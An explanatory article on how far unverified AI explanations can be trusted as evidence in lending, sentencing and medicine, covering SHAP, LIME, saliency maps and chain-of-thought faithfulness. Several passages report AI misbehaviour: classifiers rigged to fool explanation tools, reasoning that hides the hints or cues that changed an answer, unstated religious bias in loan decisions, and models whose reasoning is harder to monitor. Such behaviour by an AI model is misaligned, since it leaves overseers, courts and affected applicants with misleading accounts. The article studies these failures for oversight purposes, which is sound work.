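# Unverified explanations of AI decisions as evidence in sentencing, lending and medicine

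## What is interpretability evidence, and when is it unverified?

Lenders, courts and hospitals use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, how long a sentence should be and which treatment a patient receives. Interpretability evidence is any account of why such a system produced its output, whether people use it to defend the decision or to challenge it. The account is unverified if nobody has tested it against the model's behaviour or internal workings.

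A bank might refuse a loan after a model scores the application, and give "high debt" as the reason in its letter. The applicant will probably infer that the model was right about her risk of default, that her debt drove the score, and that the bank was entitled to refuse her. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose she would have defaulted, but the score came mostly from her postcode, which tracks ethnicity in her city. The prediction is accurate, the stated reason is false, and the bank would struggle to justify refusing her because of a stand-in for ethnicity. Or suppose she would have repaid, and the model did respond to a large debt on her file, but the debt belongs to a stranger with the same name. The letter then correctly reports what the model used, although the bank had no good ground for refusing her. Finally, suppose she would have repaid and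 her debt made no difference to the score, but she sent in a forged payslip. The bank could justifiably refuse her for the forgery, even though the prediction and the reason in the letter are both wrong.

It is hard to judge a prediction's accuracy from a single case. If a model gives a borrower a 30 per cent chance of default and she repays, her repayment alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The bank can check such estimates only across many borrowers, and it can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

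### Models and the explanations people give of them

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. To build one for lending, engineers collect records of past borrowers (their incomes, their debts, whether they repaid) and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The bank then feeds in a new application, gets a probability of default, and refuses anyone above a cut-off. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for US judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) stress that this "learning" is statistical and unlike human learning. They also caution that the risk scores some state courts use in bail, parole and sentencing may not all involve machine learning.

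A person can read the function if it is small enough. Garrett (2025), in *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence*, reproduces a rule that predicts rearrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors. It predicts no rearrest in that period for everyone else. According to Garrett, this rule predicted as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with up to 137 inputs. A model like this is interpretable, meaning that people can follow its actual calculation without a separate explanation.

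*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone checks it. The paper's example is attention, a set of weights inside a language-processing network. Some researchers had read these weights as a record of which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

Many models are too large to read, so anyone who wants to explain one needs a post hoc explanation. This is an account produced after the fact, often by separate software that feeds the model chosen inputs and records the outputs. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, surveys the common techniques.

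A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. LIME, a widely used tool, runs the model on many slight variations of the case at hand, fits a simple model to the outputs, and takes the shares from that simple model. SHAP, another such tool, uses a method from game theory to divide the output among the inputs, as if they were players splitting a team's winnings. On an image, the inputs are pixels, and software can colour each one by its share to produce a saliency map, which might show a radiologist a bright patch over one part of a lung scan.

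A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $4,000 less. Usually any of several quite different changes would have led to approval, but the applicant hears about only one.

Attributions and counterfactuals answer different questions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) argues that an explanation should answer at least one of three: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Correct answers to these questions can emphasize different factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing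 credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A SHAP-style method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor the letter names. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

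A language model, which is trained on text and generates text, can give a recommendation together with a page of reasons for it. The reasons are also generated text. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the written steps may form a valid path to the answer without being the computation that produced it.

Researchers can also examine the numbers a network computes between its input and output. One method, TCAV, describes a network's internal state using concepts people recognise, such as colour, and estimates how much a concept influences the classification. An expert using such methods might conclude that a scan classifier responds to the hospital's label in the corner of the image. The numbers come from the network itself, but this description of them is the expert's hypothesis.

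### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) specifies that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful. For example, "high debt" is a very plausible reason for refusing a loan, and it would be just as plausible if the model had ignored debt.

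It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a justification for the main model's output. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, whether or not it reflects how the main model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry in particular about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting, because it has legal consequences.

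An explanation tool's usefulness also doesn't show that its explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A hospital that showed its doctors did better with an explanation tool could not infer from this that the explanations were true.

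A short reason can also leave unclear what someone is asserting. "High debt" as the reason for refusing a loan could mean that the bank would have approved the applicant without the debt, or that the debt was enough for a refusal however good the rest of her file was. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this ambiguity causes much of the disagreement among researchers' tests of faithfulness, since different tests check different readings and can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Anyone who says that an explanation has passed a test should therefore say which reading the test checked.

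An unverified explanation may still be perfectly faithful, because "unverified" means only that its faithfulness has not been confirmed. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to differ from it on some inputs, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of case. That work is unfinished, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and their indirect tests give results that vary across tasks and models.

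### Testing the output and testing the explanation

Output validation tests how often a system's predictions are right in conditions like those it is used in. The bank would compare predicted with actual defaults among borrowers whose records were not used in training. Explanation validation tests whether the system's explanations are faithful. The bank might rerun the model with a lower debt in the applicant's file and everything else unchanged, to see whether the score changes as the letter implies.

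Accurate predictions are no evidence of accurate explanations, or the reverse. A model can predict defaults very well while the software that writes the denial letters picks the wrong reasons, and a faithful explanation can describe a model that is usually wrong. Phillips and colleagues distinguish "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy", and noted in 2021 that decision accuracy had standard measures while researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. A vendor who is asked about a model's reasons and replies with its decision accuracy has therefore not answered the question.

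### Admissibility, weight and the burden of proof

Courts distinguish between the admissibility of evidence and its weight. Admissibility is whether a decision-maker may consider an item of evidence at all, and weight is how much the item should count once it is admitted. At a jury trial, the judge decides the first and the jury decides the second. Under Rule 104 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the official print of the rules for US federal courts, the judge rules on admissibility, and the parties may still show the jury anything that bears on the evidence's weight or credibility.

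Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is an easy test to pass. But Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of, for example, unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A highly plausible explanation of unknown faithfulness is open to challenge on these grounds. Expert testimony must meet further conditions.

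The burden of proof determines who must prove something and to what standard. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, the standard for most questions of admissibility is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. If an item is relevant only when some other fact is true, that fact has to meet a lower standard, which requires only enough evidence to support a finding that it exists. Lawyers also distinguish the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince, from the burden of production, the duty to present some evidence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that in most US discrimination cases, the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to offer a competing explanation.

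Whether an untested explanation is accepted can depend on who bears the burden of proof. It fails if the party relying on it must show that it is faithful, but stands if the opponent must show that it is unfaithful. The opponent is often a defendant or a borrower with no access to the model.

### What it means to accept an explanation

At a trial, accepting an explanation can mean only letting the jury hear it. The other side can still cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the jury may give the explanation no weight. A sentencing hearing usually has no jury, and in US federal courts most of the rules of evidence do not apply to it. The judge who reads the explanation also sets the sentence, so accepting it means letting it influence the punishment.

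When a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, US law requires an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. The lender accepts an explanation of the software's decision by printing it in this notice. No judge reviews the explanation first, so it goes untested unless the lender, a regulator or the applicant tests it. In a clinic, there may be no formal step for accepting an explanation. A doctor looks at the highlighted patch on a scan, decides that the model used the right part of the image, and treats the patient accordingly. Shanklin and colleagues give this as a case where faithfulness is essential, since an unfaithful explanation could lead the doctor to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

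### Explanations offered against a system

People who challenge a decision also use interpretability evidence. The refused applicant's lawyer might hire an expert to run SHAP on the bank's model and tell a court that the applicant's postcode contributed more to her score than anything else. This is a post hoc explanation from the same family of tools as the bank's own, so it can be wrong in the same ways and needs the same testing.

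Some proof of bias makes no claim about a model's reasons. A regulator can find that a bank refuses one ethnic group twice as often as another by counting outcomes. This requires accurate records and a fair comparison, but not a validated explanation of the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that in some fields, including employment and housing, such statistics can be enough to require an explanation from the decision-maker.

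The bank's explanation in reply may be the weaker evidence. Phillips and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers built classifiers that give their usual outputs on real cases but different ones on the slightly altered inputs that tools such as LIME use. The tool's explanation then describes how the classifier treats the altered inputs, which hides the bias in its decisions about real applicants.

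## How do feature attributions and saliency maps go wrong?

People can make attributions misleading on purpose, but attributions can also mislead when everyone involved is honest, often because someone misunderstands what the numbers measure. Working through what LIME and SHAP calculate makes this mistake easier to see.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain one applicant's risk score, LIME runs the model on thousands of randomly altered copies of her file. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the resulting scores, giving more influence to copies that more closely resemble her real file. The coefficients of that sum are the attributions. A coefficient of +8 on "high debt" means that, among files similar to hers, the score tended to be about 8 points higher with the debt than without it.

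Someone has to choose how fast the weights shrink, how many copies to make and how many inputs to keep, and each choice can change the result. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation this simple. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the recorded scores and showing that figure to the user.

### SHAP: an average over every order

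Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts from a reference case and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far each switch moves the output. The size of a move can depend on which features have already switched, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of feature *i* is

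$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, and *S* is a set of features that have already switched. The term *v(S)* is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

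Suppose a model scores risk from two inputs, large debt and missed payments. It gives 10 to someone with neither, 30 to someone with only the debt, 20 to someone with only the missed payments, and 60 to someone with both. The applicant has both, and the reference case has neither. Starting from the reference case, adding the debt first raises the score by 20 points, and adding the missed payments then raises it by 30. In the other order, the missed payments add 10 and the debt adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives the debt a share of (20 + 40)/2 = 30 and the missed payments a share of (10 + 30)/2 = 20. The shares add up to 50, the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score.

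Without the debt her score would fall by 40 points, and without the missed payments it would fall by 30. These gains differ from the shares assigned to the two problems, as with the short credit history in the earlier example.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only SHAP has three attractive properties. The shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution to the model rises. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or the third. This is a good argument for SHAP, but the proof takes *v* as given, and somebody still has to choose which values stand in for the features that haven't switched yet.

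### The choice of reference case

The same applicant and the same model give quite different shares if the reference case changes:

| Reference case | Reference score | Share of debt | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt, no missed payments | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Missed payments only | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Debt only | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Every row is a correct Shapley calculation for an applicant who scores 60. A lender who could give only one reason would cite the debt if using either of the first two rows, and the missed payments if using the third.

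In practice the software usually averages over many reference cases. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a model that is a weighted sum of independent inputs, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income lowers the risk score by one point, and the applicant earns $40,000. Her income adds 10 points to her score if the reference is all applicants, who average $50,000, but subtracts 5 points if it is applicants in her trade, who average $35,000. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing which reference was used.

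*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that attributions have meaning only relative to such assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

When inputs are correlated, filling in values from other people's files can produce an applicant aged 20 with thirty years of credit history. The model's output for such a file may be arbitrary because the training data contained nothing like it. Correlation also lets equally accurate models rely on different inputs. If income and rent rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and the next a model that relies mainly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under these conditions no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Roughly, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from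 one model to the next, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added input and passes a million at twenty inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast exact method exists. Much of the software therefore relies on random sampling, as LIME does, to estimate the values, and two runs on the same file can give different results.

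*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared that noise with the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands, a small modelling choice. The model's accuracy barely changed, and at most 5.8 per cent of its classifications flipped. Yet most individual cases got a materially different SHAP attribution. The change in age's share of the attribution exceeded the noise in all six conditions for SHAP, but in only two for LIME. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so the order of the reasons may be more stable than their sizes.

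### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the tracings. A map that neatly outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the photograph, not how the network recognised the bird.

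To find out which maps had this problem, the researchers replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, and recomputed the maps as they went. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change.

Scrambling the network changed plain gradient maps, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would move the output. It also changed maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the network's later layers. But maps from Guided Backprop, which alters the gradient calculation to give cleaner pictures, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Maps from Integrated Gradients still looked similar to the originals, although their positive and negative values no longer matched.

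In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They point out that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

Later work weakened the case against particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a digit is the only thing in an image, even an untrained network may respond to it. An accurate map would then highlight the digit both before and after the network's weights are scrambled. They built tasks without this flaw. In one, an espresso appeared beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the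 untrained one, so it passed on this task. They still agree that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the randomization test. A map of random noise scores very well on it, because the noise is different each time. Scrambling the later layers also leaves the earlier ones intact, so if those earlier layers don't respond to part of an image, such as a patch of lake, a faithful map should still leave it unmarked. When the researchers instead blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did better than the plain gradient, whereas the scrambling test had ranked them the other way round.

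Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image classifier. Given these replies, however, passing the test means little, because noise also passes. A failure is a reason to investigate the method on that network and task, but not enough reason to reject it everywhere.

### When methods disagree about one prediction

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods calculate different things, so they can produce different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it.

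The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. They trained models on one dataset, which covered 4,937 defendants with seven features each, to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant high or low risk. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features each, and worse still on news articles. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of the picture, but two gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost uncorrelated.

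Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and industry, and asked which explanation they would rely on. When the pair included KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP in the study, participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time. Roughly a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how new it was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgment of plausibility.

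The paper reports that 86 per cent of practitioners settle such disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to settle them. That figure comes from only the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Two of the 14 said they would measure faithfulness.

Recent credit studies find milder conflict. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features overall but ranked features differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings because this produces a third ranking that neither method supports.

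*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement across methods as a sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely before acting. This seems sensible for an analyst, but agreement is weak proof that an explanation is faithful to the model. LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on artificial files, so if the model behaves unusually on those files, both explanations can be wrong in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that their explanations agree. Because the developer has built in that agreement, it loses much of its value as an independent check.

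### What the impossibility theorems prove

An applicant who hears that her income raised her risk score will probably want to know whether earning a little more would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at questions like this.

The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function.

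Suppose a model's only input is income, an applicant's risk score is 50, and the reference average is 30. Completeness then requires income's share to be 20, whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's own level. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near a case and any share, some model has both. This is possible because the share depends partly on how the model treats reference cases far from the applicant's, so a change there can offset any difference close by.

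Suppose someone uses the shares to judge whether a model's score rises or falls with income. Their rule has a worst-case rate of correctly identifying models whose score rises, and another for models whose score falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The result needs three assumptions:

- The range of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of joined straight pieces, as neural networks of moderate size are.
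- The feature varies continuously, and some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about.
- The rule has to work for every model in the range, so a single bad model counts against it.

The third assumption is the easiest to object to, since a bank has one trained model and not the worst one imaginable. Bilodeau and colleagues respond first with a family of very simple curves, too simple for the main theorem to apply, and show that the sign of the share is wrong for between a quarter and a half of them. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approvals. To get the true answer for a given case, they varied one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and reran the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets,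 but every method was near chance on images.

The theorems don't rule out every use of these methods. If the model is a plain weighted sum, all of them recover its behaviour, and for a small enough change in a feature, the gradient gives the right answer. Shapley shares also correctly divide the gap between one output and a reference average, which is a legitimate thing to want to know. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. This test would never raise a false alarm and would catch a real dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, provided that the model's output can't jump too abruptly.

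### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examine what happens when the person who chooses the explanation method has a stake in the result. Developers looking for a fault in their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank and an applicant it has refused have conflicting interests, because the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Bordt and colleagues class loans, bail and sentencing as adversarial, and medical diagnosis as mostly cooperative, since a company that makes a diagnostic tool wants to help the doctors who use it.

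In an adversarial setting, the explainer makes every choice described above. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to a single prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to the first of twelve inputs, while a counterfactual method gave the largest share to the ninth. They also trained two different kinds of model on the same medical data. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each, so whoever chooses between two equally good models also chooses between two sets of reasons. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. Counterfactuals give the explainer even more choice, with over 100 available for each applicant in the German loan data.

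Whoever provides the explanation doesn't have to falsify anything. Each explanation is a proper output of a recognised method, so the applicant has no obvious grounds for calling it wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing how it treats different groups.

Their evidence shows how much freedom an explainer has, not how often banks or courts' suppliers exploit it. The argument also depends on the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. That seems right for an open "why?", but much less so for "would this application have succeeded with $4,000 less debt?", which has one correct answer that anyone with access to the model can check. A rule that fixed the question, the method and the reference data in advance would remove much of the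 explainer's freedom, but it is uncertain how far such rules can go. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting in which people use an explanation can justify some of these choices, but find that others stay open even in a regulated field such as lending. Bordt and colleagues add that the explainer would still choose the model, and that an examiner would struggle to show that an accurate model was the wrong one to use.

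### Debugging and narrow questions

Bordt and colleagues accept that attributions help people find faults in models. The standard demonstration comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

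The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Still, the students only needed to form a good suspicion, which a developer could then test by showing the model a picture of a husky in snow. People who can't run such a test may become more confident without performing any better, as the analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) did when they saw Shapley explanations.

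Attributions can also identify which inputs a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues checked this with small text classifiers that used at most ten words per document, so the words that mattered were known, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested six larger models by deleting inputs. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average and flipped 22.5 per cent of the predictions, compared with 4.7 points and 5.2 per cent for five features removed at random. LIME's rankings did nearly as well as SHAP's.

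Other tests of faithfulness might give different results, but this result is compatible with the impossibility theorems. A ranking can identify the inputs that matter most to a freight model or a lender's model without showing whether slightly increasing any one of them would raise or lower the score.

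## Are a model's own stated reasons, or a look inside the network, more reliable?

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. Language models add two other kinds of evidence: the reasons a model writes for its answer, and the numbers it computes along the way. Anyone can read the written reasons, but examining the numbers takes specialists with full access to the model, including its weights. Those specialists can also experiment on the computation.

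### The hint experiment

Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer switches to B, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. They then report the percentage of switched answers for which it did.

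*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this line of work to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features in a prompt could shift models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length and detail were not signs of faithfulness.

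Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights), using 498 questions and similar hints. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied little with model size but a lot with the kind of hint. It was 79 per cent for a supposedly stolen answer key, 54 per cent for the professor's opinion, and only 36 per cent for a claim that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation.

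These percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's study against 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. Because the researchers chose the hints, none of these figures estimates how often a lender's system would give a wrong reason in everyday use.

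Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which a refused applicant would be more likely to see. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The models only had to choose among four options, so brief answers may explain part of the gap. Still, a bank that kept only the final answers would have lost most of the evidence that a hint had influenced them.

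### Newer models and less obvious cues

These tests put the hints in the question itself. A loan-assessment system might instead pick up a cue from an email or record it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied this with 15 open-weight models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied material that revealed the user's politics. The material arrived either in the user's message or as a software tool's output. It either summarised the user's preference or left the model to infer it from raw items such as emails and browsing history.

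Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the user's preference, depending on the condition. Among those answers, the reasoning less often included a decision to suit the user when the cue came through the tool rather than the message, and when it was implicit rather than explicit. Both patterns held for all 15 models. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A matching answer doesn't prove the cue caused it, although the researchers counted only cases where the same model took no firm side without the cue.

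One remedy is to instruct the model to attribute every piece of information to its source and state how each source shaped the answer. When Gema and colleagues tried this, the difference in unacknowledged influence between cues from a tool and cues in the user's message shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, it shrank mostly because unacknowledged influence became more common for cues in the user's message. They also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer suited a preference it could discover. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, its performance was 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning visible and at most 0.02 lower with the reasoning hidden.

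Gema and colleagues tested no closed models, and the strongest closed models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

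### Loan decisions with an unstated influence

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a task close to a real lending decision. Seven language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model read a sample of the applications and suggested attributes that might matter. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and compared the decisions. The researchers reported an unstated bias if the attribute shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

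In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. Neither response mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. A refusal letter based on this reasoning would have given "high debt" as the reason.

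One reversed decision proves little, since any added sentence might tip a borderline application. The bias shows in the totals. Applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, yet the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. An effect of that size means that religion made no difference to most applicants. Finding out whether it affected a particular refusal would require rerunning that application.

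The experiments' results can be used to estimate how strongly an omission from the reasoning suggests that a factor had no influence. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that religion did or didn't influence a refusal, and assumes that the reasoning cites religion only when it did. If reasoning cites a real influence 70 per cent of the time, as in Young's overall result, then finding no mention of religion lowers the probability that it had an influence from 50 to 23 per cent. If reasoning cites a real influence only 12.4 per cent of the time, the omission is almost no evidence, because it lowers the probability only to 47 per cent.

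A mention is more informative. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is unfaithful, because it only has to correlate with the behaviour that the monitor is looking for. If a loan model's reasoning refers to the applicant's religion, that is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that religion affected the decision. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also summarises, cut short or corrupted models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed. The size of the effect varied considerably between tasks, so the written steps sometimes have little influence on the answer.

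### How researchers experiment on a network's internals

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. For every piece of text, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these internals, look for features and circuits. Features are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, and circuits are sets of components that together carry out a task.

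A researcher might collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, notice that they all concern missed payments, and label it a missed-payments neuron. This label is only a guess based on correlation. To test it, the researcher can set the neuron's activation to zero while the model is running, replace it with the neuron's activation on a different application (patching), or add a chosen pattern to the model's activations (steering). If patching in the activation from an applicant with missed payments raises the risk score of an applicant without any, the label has passed a causal test.

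These tests need controls, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, switched off circuits in five models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For most tasks, switching off the circuit hurt accuracy more than switching off a random set of components of the same size, which is the usual standard for judging a circuit. But switching off a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage. With one method of finding circuits, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off other tasks' circuits did on average. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points.

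Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. But the neurons that recurred across at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example. A circuit found by averaging over many loan applications might therefore be a poor guide to how the model handled any one of them.

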